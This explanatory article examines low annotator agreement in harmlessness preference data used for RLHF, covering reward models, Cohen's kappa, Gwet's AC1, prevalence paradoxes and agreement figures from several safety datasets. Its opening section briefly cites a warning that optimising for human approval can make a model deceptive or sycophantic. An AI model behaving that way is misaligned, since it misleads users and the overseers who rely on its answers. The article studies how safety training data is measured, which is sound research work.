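# Low annotator agreement and the limits of harmlessness training data

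## What is harmlessness data, and how is agreement about it measured?

Harmlessness data is a collection of human judgements about how harmful a language model's responses are. Developers use it to train chatbots and other systems that generate text. The people who make the judgements, called annotators, are often paid crowdworkers. They typically read two responses to the same prompt and say which is more harmful. Developers usually train models on these choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLHF as an effective way to teach models beneficial behaviour, but warns that optimising too much for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic.

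Annotators often disagree about harm, which may limit how much a model can learn from their choices. The effect depends on how the choices are used in training and on what the agreement figures measure.

### From one annotator's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user complains that her flatmate keeps eating her food and asks how to get back at him. One response suggests hiding very hot chilli sauce in her next sandwich. The other suggests leaving a sarcastic note on the fridge, where his friends will see it. An annotator judges the first response more harmful. The two responses and that label form a preference pair.

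Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected about 44,000 harmlessness pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers let them judge harm by their own intuitions, without a definition, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Crowdworkers could also state how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset contains no ties. They later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor.

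Developers can't ask a person to judge every response that a chatbot produces during training, so they use a reward model instead. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Some papers call it a preference model or, where a higher score means more harm, a cost model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from a chat model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still uses essentially the same design.

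The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is the logistic function of the difference:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between scores. Nobody can therefore tell from a score of 3 whether a response is safe.

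Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. If the note scores 2 points above the sandwich, a label favouring the note adds a loss of 0.13, and a label favouring the sandwich adds 2.13. The more evenly annotators are split, the smaller the score gap that minimises the average loss. If 70 annotators in 100 favour the note, that gap is 0.85, where the formula gives the note a 70% probability of being chosen.

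Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that training brings the Bradley-Terry probabilities as close as possible to the true preference probabilities, and matches them exactly if some set of scores can do so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. It also notes that annotators may differ in their preferences, and that choices between two responses aren't enough to identify the kinds of annotator in the data. The formula can still fit well in practice. Bai and colleagues found that score gaps predicted choices very accurately for a model trained only on helpfulness pairs, but slightly underestimated people's consistency when the training data also included harmlessness pairs.

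In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Touvron and colleagues did part of this step by sampling several answers to each prompt and training the chatbot on the highest-scoring one. They used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. Through this process, the verdict on the chilli sandwich makes the chatbot slightly less likely to recommend tampering with food.

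Some developers get harmlessness labels from a model. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) explains that in Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses using a written list of principles, and its choices replace those of human annotators.

### Two kinds of harm label

An annotator can also judge a single response as safe or unsafe. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of label. Their crowdworkers first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers then ranked several responses to the same prompt by harmlessness, placing every safe response above every unsafe one. They agreed on about 82% of the safe/unsafe labels but only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons.

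The choice between responses and the safe/unsafe label record different information. An annotator might call both flatmate responses safe, or both unsafe, and still find the sandwich worse. The safe/unsafe label would miss that difference, and the choice alone wouldn't show whether the annotator considered either response safe.

The missing threshold matters when a developer wants a model to block harmful responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tried to supply it by training a cost model on safe/unsafe labels as well as on pairs. Each label works as a comparison with an imagined response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The cost model should give an unsafe response a higher cost than the imagined one, and a safe response a lower cost. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that such a model can rate a harmless response as unsafe merely because the other response in the pair was even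 safer. It shows a response labelled safe to which the *Safe RLHF* model gave a harm score of 0.80.

### Observed agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is observed agreement (A), the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It has an obvious weakness, since two people who toss coins will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

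κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the agreement expected by chance. Take two annotators who each label the same 100 responses:

| | Second annotator: unsafe | Second annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: unsafe | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First annotator: safe | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 30 + 45 = 75 of the 100 responses, so A is 0.75. E is the agreement we would expect if both assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates. Both would then say "unsafe" with probability 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and "safe" with probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, so E is 0.51. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49, which means the annotators achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

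Kappa is easier to calculate when annotators choose between two responses. If the responses appear in random order, annotators pick each position about half the time, so E is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly 2A − 1. Agreement of 60% then gives a kappa of about 0.20.

Other coefficients handle cases that Cohen's does not:

- **Fleiss' kappa** covers more than two annotators. It takes, for each item, the share of annotator pairs that agree (60% if four annotators out of five give the same label), and it needs the same number of labels on every item.
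- **Krippendorff's alpha**, common in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts and media), is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.
- **Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, so it falls less when one category dominates. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

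*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and unordered labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) states more exactly that alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two annotators' rates before computing chance agreement. Pi and kappa both round to 0.49 in the table above, but the choice of coefficient can matter far more when one label is rare.

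According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most did not report annotator agreement statistics in their methods sections.

### The annotator split

Kappa and related statistics summarise agreement across a whole dataset. For a single preference pair, the useful quantity is the annotator split (q), the share of the annotator population that would pick the first response. This is in effect what Pukdee and colleagues call the conditional preference distribution. For the flatmate pair, q is 0.7 if the note is the first response and annotators are asked which response is less harmful.

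The split determines how often annotators agree. Two annotators drawn at random both pick the note with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both pick the sandwich with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so they agree 58% of the time. If a fraction q of annotators pick one option and the rest pick the other, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% when q is 0.9 and 50% when q is 0.5.

Datasets rarely show q directly, because labels cost money. In the first release of BeaverTails, one crowdworker labeled each question and answer, and in the larger release an average of 3.34 did. Three labels cannot reliably separate a split of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Knowing q also wouldn't explain why annotators disagree. The 30% who chose the sandwich as less harmful may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button, or they may believe that humiliating someone in front of his friends is worse than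 burning his tongue. Careless mistakes are random errors that cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic disagreement caused by different moral standards remains.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement figures are evidence of reliability (whether repeated judgements agree), but not of validity (whether the judgements measure what they are meant to measure). James warns that an oversimplified or biased guideline can produce high agreement. A rule that every response mentioning alcohol is harmful would be easy to apply consistently, but it would wrongly label a recipe for beef in red wine as harmful.

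A single annotator can be reliable in the same misleading way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person answers consistently from day to day, but answers a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

Choices between two responses can also be a poor measure of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices with the scores they gave the same responses for harmlessness and accuracy. When a clinician preferred one response but scored the other higher on either criterion, the study reversed the preference label, then ranked the models again. A clinician may prefer a response for its clarity or tone, so even unanimous choices would not establish which response is safer.

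### What "ceiling" can mean

People often say that low annotator agreement puts a ceiling on what a model can learn. "Ceiling" can mean a limit on test scores, a limit on learning, or the absence of a single right answer.

In the narrowest sense, the limit is an accuracy ceiling (C), the highest accuracy any model can reach when scored against single annotators' labels. For the flatmate pair, the best prediction is "the note", which matches a randomly drawn annotator 70% of the time. Researchers have often used agreement to estimate this limit. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, had as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. James, citing earlier work, advises against treating agreement as a hard limit. The flatmate pair shows why, because its annotators agree with each other 58% of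 the time, well below the 70% a model can reach.

A model can learn the judgement behind the labels well even if errors in the labels limit its test score. Suppose the 30% all made careless mistakes and the note really is less harmful. A model that always picks the note is right every time but scores only 70% on the test. Random errors like these mean that the model needs more labels, but they need not stop it from learning the correct answer.

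That reasoning assumes that there is a correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind how preference labels are usually used: each person holds a preference, the task captures it, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept these assumptions as reasonable where one response is clearly better, but doubt them for contested questions such as harm. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The flips could come from careless labelling or from people who had no settled view, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. If the 30% sincerely think humiliation is the greater harm, collecting more labels will give a more precise measure of the split but won't settle whose standard the chatbot should follow.

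## How often do annotators agree about which response is more harmful?

Annotators who compare two responses for harm agree only slightly more often than chance. In Ji and colleagues' BeaverTails data, they agreed 61% of the time. Annotators who judge one response at a time, against a written rule or a list of harms, often agree on more than 80% of items. All these figures depend on who the annotators were and which items they judged.

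### Anthropic's studies of 2022

The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported comes from about 320 pairs and measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. The pairs came from a test set that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, so the figure doesn't measure agreement about harm alone. About 44,000 of the 140,000 pairs in the full dataset concerned harm, so if the researchers sampled in proportion, about 100 of the 320 did. Sampling error alone gives the 63% a margin of about five percentage points either way, and for 100 pairs the margin would be nearly ten.

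The sample may also have been harder than the rest of the data. The researchers suspected this because their reward model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on these pairs than on the full test set. But the dataset leaves out the pairs on which crowdworkers' preferences were weakest, and people probably disagree most about those.

Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not for how often they agreed on labels, on the theory that people who wrote interesting dialogue would also judge well. When Anthropic made this selection, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the habits of a few people could have had a large effect on the labels.

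Other researchers have since relabelled parts of the dataset. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three members of a research lab judged 80 harmlessness pairs and 80 helpfulness pairs. Their final label, usually decided by majority, contradicted the original on 25% of the pairs. They could also call both responses good or both bad, so they didn't necessarily agree with the original label on the other 75%.

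In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) measured agreement about whole conversations. Crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of these transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa across the three reviewers and the original crowdworker was 0.32.

Part of that disagreement was about degree. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 0 and 4. When the researchers merged the scale into two groups, 0 to 2 and 3 to 4, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it further, to 0.55. Attackers knew what they had been trying to get from the model, and may have judged their own success generously. Even so, the researchers described agreement on what counts as a successful attack as poor to fair.

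### Converting the BeaverTails figures to kappa

BeaverTails used more than 70 crowdworkers with at least a college-level education, and a quality-control department checked their work. The crowdworkers made three kinds of judgement about answers from the same model, Alpaca-7B. Converting their raw agreement rates to kappa makes the rates easier to compare, because chance agreement may differ between the three kinds of judgement.

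Overall, 44.64% of the safe/unsafe labels were safe and 55.36% were unsafe. If every crowdworker used the labels at these rates, two of them would agree by chance with probability 0.4464² + 0.5536², or 0.506. Kappa is then (0.8168 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.63. For the comparisons, chance agreement is one half if each response is equally likely to be preferred.

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
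|---|---|---|---|
| Is this response safe or unsafe? | 81.68% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Which response is more helpful? | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Which response is less harmful? | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |

The conversion to kappa assumes that the published percentages are the shares of crowdworker pairs that agreed. It also assumes that crowdworkers were about equally strict, but a difference in strictness would change the result little. If one crowdworker called 45% of responses unsafe and another called 65% unsafe, chance agreement would be 48.5% and kappa would be 0.64.

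Annotators agreed only slightly less often on harmlessness comparisons than on helpfulness comparisons, so their low agreement seems to have more to do with comparing two responses than with judging harm in particular.

The harmlessness agreement figure is harder to interpret because crowdworkers had to rank safe responses above unsafe ones. While ranking, they could see a safe/unsafe label on each response, and they had to follow it unless they flagged it as wrong. If everyone saw the same labels, they would almost always agree on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. If such pairs made up a fifth of the total, agreement on the rest would be about 51%, close to chance. But several people labelled each response, so different crowdworkers may have seen different labels when they ranked it. In that case, the rule would have forced some of them to disagree.

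### Agreement about which response is better overall

Annotators also disagree about general quality, though often less. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, agreed 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened these labellers, given them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A separate group that OpenAI hadn't screened agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

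OpenAI at first asked its labellers whether an output was potentially harmful. It dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Instead, it asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a more recent study, found almost the same level of agreement on general preferences. Pairs of annotators made the same choice 72.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

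Agreement on helpfulness can also be much lower. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online to relabel 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with three people labeling each pair. They chose this part because people in a pilot study found its instructions more intuitive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% agreement on a choice between two responses. The new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

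Agreement on general quality and helpfulness ranges from about 62% to 77%, and the BeaverTails figure for harm is just below that range. Differences in the instructions and in the choice of response pairs could easily explain the gap.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of harm have reported much higher agreement, mostly for judgements of single items. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025), who work at Appen, a company that supplies annotated data, found an alpha of 0.799. Their 17 trained annotators rated 2,904 responses from four models on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The prompts, half of which included images, were attempts to elicit illegal, unethical or false content.

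The responses were easy to tell apart, which probably raised agreement. Annotators rated about 62% of Pixtral 12B's responses as harmful, compared with about 11% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha is higher when items differ widely, because random ratings would then disagree more often. Among responses from a single model, alpha ranged from 0.534 to 0.818.

A follow-up by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gives different alphas for the same ratings, along with rates of exact agreement:

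| Model | Alpha, 2025 paper | Alpha, 2026 paper | Exact agreement, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.936 | 79% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 0.862 | 60% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 0.691 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 0.280 | 64% |

The two papers may have treated refusals differently. Annotators gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 the lowest harm rating 89% of the time, so two ratings picked at random would match about 80% of the time. Exact agreement of 64% looks too low, since it is below chance. It would make sense if the later paper counted refusals as a sixth level, which would lower chance agreement to about 60%. Van Doren and Ford had already noticed that over half of the disagreements about Claude were over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, which someone who read only the alpha might mistake for disagreement about harm.

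In the same follow-up, twelve annotators rated newer models, including GPT-5 (alpha 0.276) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (alpha 0.360). Across all eight models, annotators who disagreed were usually only one step apart on the scale.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a prompt was harmful, then kept the prompts with a predicted probability between 35% and 65%. Many of these hid the user's purpose behind a story or a role-play. Six university students rated the prompts, without any responses, on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 after the researchers merged the scale into safe and harmful.

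These students had the advantage of practising on 30 shared prompts before the main work, and they could flag prompts that were too ambiguous to label, nonsensical, or repeated. The researchers removed 11% of the labels, mostly because of these flags. Agreement would probably have been lower without the option to flag prompts.

Annotators tend to agree more often when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a response broke one particular rule, and they agreed on 80 of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a safety system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they agreed on 85.5% of them.

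Disagreement can remain even when annotators have a written rule. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave annotators in 13 language settings a response, a risk category and the relevant safety rule. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels only 72.6% of the time. A language model produced those labels, and the researchers wrote the responses to be close to the border between safe and unsafe.

Language models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several models labeled BeaverTails responses as safe or unsafe, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of them. The paper predicts that human annotators would disagree more. The BeaverTails crowdworkers' disagreement rate was 18%, within the models' range, although the two figures may not cover the same responses.

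These recent figures all come from research papers, not from the system cards that developers publish with new models, so they are weak evidence about how consistently annotators label the training data for today's leading chatbots.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Some of the older figures come from comparisons between two responses, while annotators in the recent harm studies judged single items, often with a rule to apply. These numbers therefore don't show that annotators became more reliable between 2022 and 2026.

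InstructGPT and *BabelSafe* both report 72.6% agreement, but they measure different things. The InstructGPT figure is how often two people made the same choice between responses, while the *BabelSafe* figure is how often one person's verdict matched a model's label. If the model's labels were often wrong, people in *BabelSafe* could agree with each other far more than 72.6% of the time.

Kappa also depends on how clear-cut the examples are. Ganguli and colleagues and Ferrao and colleagues both reported a kappa of 0.55 for binary labels, but Ganguli's annotators labelled transcripts from a random sample of attacks on two models, while Ferrao's student annotators labelled prompts that were borderline by design. The students may well have been the more consistent judges, since clear-cut cases would probably have raised their score.

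Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which judgements to count. *Guarding with Judgment* reports 91% agreement, and a kappa of 0.82, on items where both annotators chose either "warn" or "review". This excludes every item that one annotator marked "warn" and the other marked "allow". The figure measures how well the annotators distinguished the two middle options after both had ruled out the other two, which is much easier than choosing among all four.

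Reported agreement also depends on the statistic. Touvron and colleagues used AC2 for Llama 2, and AC2 can be much higher than kappa on the same labels. Averaging grades can also raise reliability considerably. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.57 for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, but the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.80. The second figure is of little use for judging a dataset with one label per pair, such as the one Bai and colleagues collected.

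Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. The BeaverTails crowdworkers came from one team and judged answers from one model, so the difference between a kappa of 0.63 for safe/unsafe labels and 0.22 for harmlessness comparisons is unlikely to come from the choice of people. But the two tasks differ in difficulty. Labeling a polite refusal safe and bomb-making instructions unsafe is much easier than deciding which of two sets of bomb-making instructions is less harmful.

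## Why does kappa fall when harmful responses are rare?

Most responses from a well-trained chatbot are safe, so a random sample of them contains few harmful ones. Two annotators can agree on more than 80% of such a sample and still have a kappa close to zero. This is partly a flaw in kappa, which can count far too much of the agreement as chance, and researchers often report a different coefficient for that reason. But a low kappa also reflects a real weakness in the labels. When harmful responses are rare, most of the responses that an annotator marks as harmful may be safe.

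### Two annotators who are right 90% of the time

Suppose two annotators label single responses as harmful or safe. Each is right 90% of the time, on harmful and safe responses alike, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of responses, regardless of how many are harmful.

Chance agreement depends on how many responses are harmful. If 2% are, an annotator labels 90% of those and 10% of the rest as harmful, or 11.6% of all responses. Two people who labeled responses at random at that rate would agree on 0.116² + 0.884², or 79.5%, of them. The real annotators agree on 82.0%, which is only slightly better, so their kappa is (0.820 − 0.795) / (1 − 0.795), or 0.12.

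| Truly harmful | Labelled harmful | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 82% | 79.5% | 0.12 |

Some algebra shows where the loss comes from. Write p for the prevalence (the share of responses that are truly harmful) and r for the share that an annotator labels harmful. For these two annotators, kappa simplifies to

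κ = 0.64 × p(1 − p) / (r(1 − r))

The denominator, r(1 − r), is the variance of the labels, which measures how much they differ between responses. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from real differences between responses. When half the responses are harmful, real differences account for 64% of the variance. When 2% are harmful, real differences account for 12%, and mistakes account for the rest. The share falls because there is less harm to detect, while annotators still wrongly flag one safe response in ten.

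The effect is small for the BeaverTails safe/unsafe labels, because about 55% of them were "unsafe". It is also small for choices between two responses, unless annotators can answer "equal" and do so for most pairs.

### The two paradoxes and the adjusted kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this fall in kappa in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* as the first of two paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with sets of 100 cases that two raters classify as "yes" or "no".

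In the first paradox, kappa is low despite high agreement because one category dominates. Two of their examples have the same observed agreement, 85 out of 100 cases. In one, the raters agree on 40 yeses and 45 noes, and kappa is 0.70. In the other, they agree on 80 yeses and 5 noes, and kappa is 0.32.

The second paradox concerns raters who use the categories at different rates. Take two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, one rater says "yes" 60 times and the other 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, one says "yes" 60 times and the other only 30 times, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair differ far more in how often they say "yes", yet their kappa is twice as high. This is because they would agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement is further above the chance level.

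In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed reporting two indices beside kappa, one for each effect. Applied to harm labels, the prevalence index (PI) is the number of items that both annotators call harmful minus the number that both call safe, divided by the total. The bias index (BI) is the number that only the first annotator calls harmful minus the number that only the second does, again divided by the total. Together with observed agreement (A), they determine kappa exactly:

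κ = (2A − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

At a given level of observed agreement A, kappa is lower when one category is much more common than the other, which raises PI², and higher when the annotators use the categories at different rates, which raises BI². Setting both indices to zero leaves 2A − 1, which Byrt and colleagues called the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. For the two annotators who are each 90% accurate, it is 0.64 at every prevalence.

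The adjusted kappa is observed agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to the 82%. It matches the kappa for a balanced set only if agreement would be the same there, and often it wouldn't be. Suppose two annotators each recognise 60% of harmful responses and 98% of safe ones. At a prevalence of 2%, they agree on 95% of responses and their adjusted kappa is 0.90. On a set that is half harmful, they would agree on 74%, with an actual kappa of 0.39. The adjusted figure is high even though each annotator misses 40% of harmful responses, because the original sample contained so few of them.

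### Gwet's correction for chance

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traced the paradoxes to the way kappa estimates chance agreement and offered AC1 as a more stable alternative. AC1 differs from kappa only in E. If q is the average share of labels that say "harmful", then for two categories

E = 2q(1 − q)

Expected chance agreement (E) is 0.5 in both kappa and Gwet's AC1 when annotators use both labels equally often. As one label becomes rare, E climbs towards 1 in kappa but falls towards 0 in AC1. For annotators who are each correct 90% of the time, AC1 therefore rises from 0.64 when half the responses are harmful to 0.74 when 10% are and 0.77 when 2% are, while kappa falls sharply.

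Gwet reasons that an agreement is lucky only if at least one annotator was guessing. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, explain that people guess when an item doesn't fit the instructions. Two people who guess between two categories agree half the time, so chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. Gwet's formula for chance agreement fits this account, since it multiplies one half by 4q(1 − q), an estimate of how often someone guesses. The estimate is highest when the labels are evenly split and falls to zero when everyone always gives the same label.

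The study compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders by pairs of trained interviewers. One pair saw eight patients and agreed that seven did not have avoidant personality disorder, but disagreed about the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86, close to the observed agreement of 88%. The researchers concluded that AC1 was the better coefficient. But if both interviewers had diagnosed the eighth patient with the disorder, kappa would have been 1. The sample had only one possible case, so neither coefficient could show whether this pair can recognise the disorder.

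### Is the low kappa only a distortion?

Critics of kappa often treat the low values as an artefact of the formula. The labels themselves are a better test. Here is what the two 90% annotators produce, on average, from 1,000 responses of which 20 are harmful:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 26 | 90 | 116 |
| First annotator: safe | 90 | 794 | 884 |
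| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The first annotator finds 18 of the 20 harmful responses but also flags 98 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 "harmful" labels, or 15.5%, are correct, compared with 99.8% of the "safe" labels. The share of "harmful" labels that are correct would rise to 50% if 10% of the responses were harmful, and to 90% if half were. A developer who trained a filter on one annotator's labels from this sample would give it more than five safe responses labeled "harmful" for every harmful response labeled correctly.

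A second opinion helps. Of the 26 responses that both annotators flag, about 16 are truly harmful, or 62%.

In a 1990 companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each category as a remedy. Agreement on "harmful" is the probability that, if one annotator gives that label, the other does too. Here it is 26 out of 116, or 22%, while agreement on "safe" is 90%. Readers can at least tell from a kappa of 0.12 that something is wrong with these labels, which they could not tell from an AC1 of 0.77.

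The same pattern appears in real judgements of harm. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models reply to people in crisis, three licensed clinicians decided whether replies met particular criteria, such as containing no dangerous suggestions. The paper argues that low kappas on several of these criteria are mostly an artefact of prevalence, and prefers AC1. Its published agreement rates and kappas are enough to work out how often the clinicians agreed on the rarer answer:

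| What the criterion concerned | Share of rarer answer | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rarer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming the user's distress | 45% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 15% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Avoiding moralising | 10% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Stating that the model is not a clinician | 5% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 31% |

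In *DistressBench*, when one clinician judged that a reply failed the criterion on harmful suggestions, a second clinician agreed less than half the time. The paper is right that the clinicians usually gave the same verdict, but their low kappa on this criterion still matters because a safety test is meant to find failures. The yes-or-no grades in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* look similar. Annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in 11.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. Those figures imply that two annotators agreed in 88% of cases overall, but that when one answered "yes", the other did so 48% of the time.

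Skewed prevalence doesn't always make kappa low. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge 1,139 answers to legal questions. Chance agreement was 74.7% both for whether an answer was correct and for whether the source passages supported it. The models agreed on correctness 94.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77, and on support 84.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.38. The paper attributes the lower kappa to the high share of fully supported answers, but since chance agreement was the same for both judgments, the kappas differ because the models disagreed more about support.

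AC1 can be high even when evaluators rarely agree on which items belong to the rare category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators judged whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The paper reports observed agreement of 84.2%, but AC1 cannot exceed observed agreement if both count pairs of evaluators. The 84.2% is therefore probably the share of trials on which all three agreed, which would make pairwise agreement about 89.5%. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. If 84.2% does mean three-way agreement, nine trials received at least one "community" label, and only one of them received two.

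Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 in all cases, but they also distinguish between a category that really is common and one that evaluators choose out of habit. Their data contain both. They explain that most of the trials probably did randomise individuals, but that on a question about trial design, the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the standard one. The low kappa for that question (0.23, compared with an AC1 of 0.78) pointed to a problem they had noticed themselves.

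Suppose one of the 90% annotators stops reading and labels all 1,000 responses safe. Agreement with the other annotator rises from 82% to 88%, and AC1 rises from 0.77 to 0.87, but kappa falls from 0.12 to 0. Zero is correct, because the first annotator's labels no longer depend on the responses. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, two annotators checked the output of an automated system. Kappa was exactly 0 on some sets where one of them gave every item the same label. The paper treats this as a known defect of kappa and cites the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability, but AC1 can also be high when one annotator has stopped reading.

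### What counts as agreement by chance?

Content analysis researchers have argued over the same issue for years. In 2013, Xinshu Zhao, Jun Liu and Ke Deng objected to how kappa and Krippendorff's alpha estimate chance agreement. They argued that these coefficients are calculated as if annotators decided in advance how many items to put in each category, then filled those quotas at random. But real annotators read the items, and if they label 95% of responses safe because 95% are safe, it makes little sense to attribute most of their agreement to chance.

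Klaus Krippendorff argued that such results are not paradoxical, because reliability depends on whether labels distinguish between items. When nearly every item in a sample gets the same label, there is little evidence that they do. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays silent for a year in a house without a fire has been right every day, but its silence doesn't show that it would detect a fire. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, make a related argument for correcting for chance, because doing so accounts for the difficulty of the task. When almost all responses are safe, it is easy for annotators to agree that they are safe.

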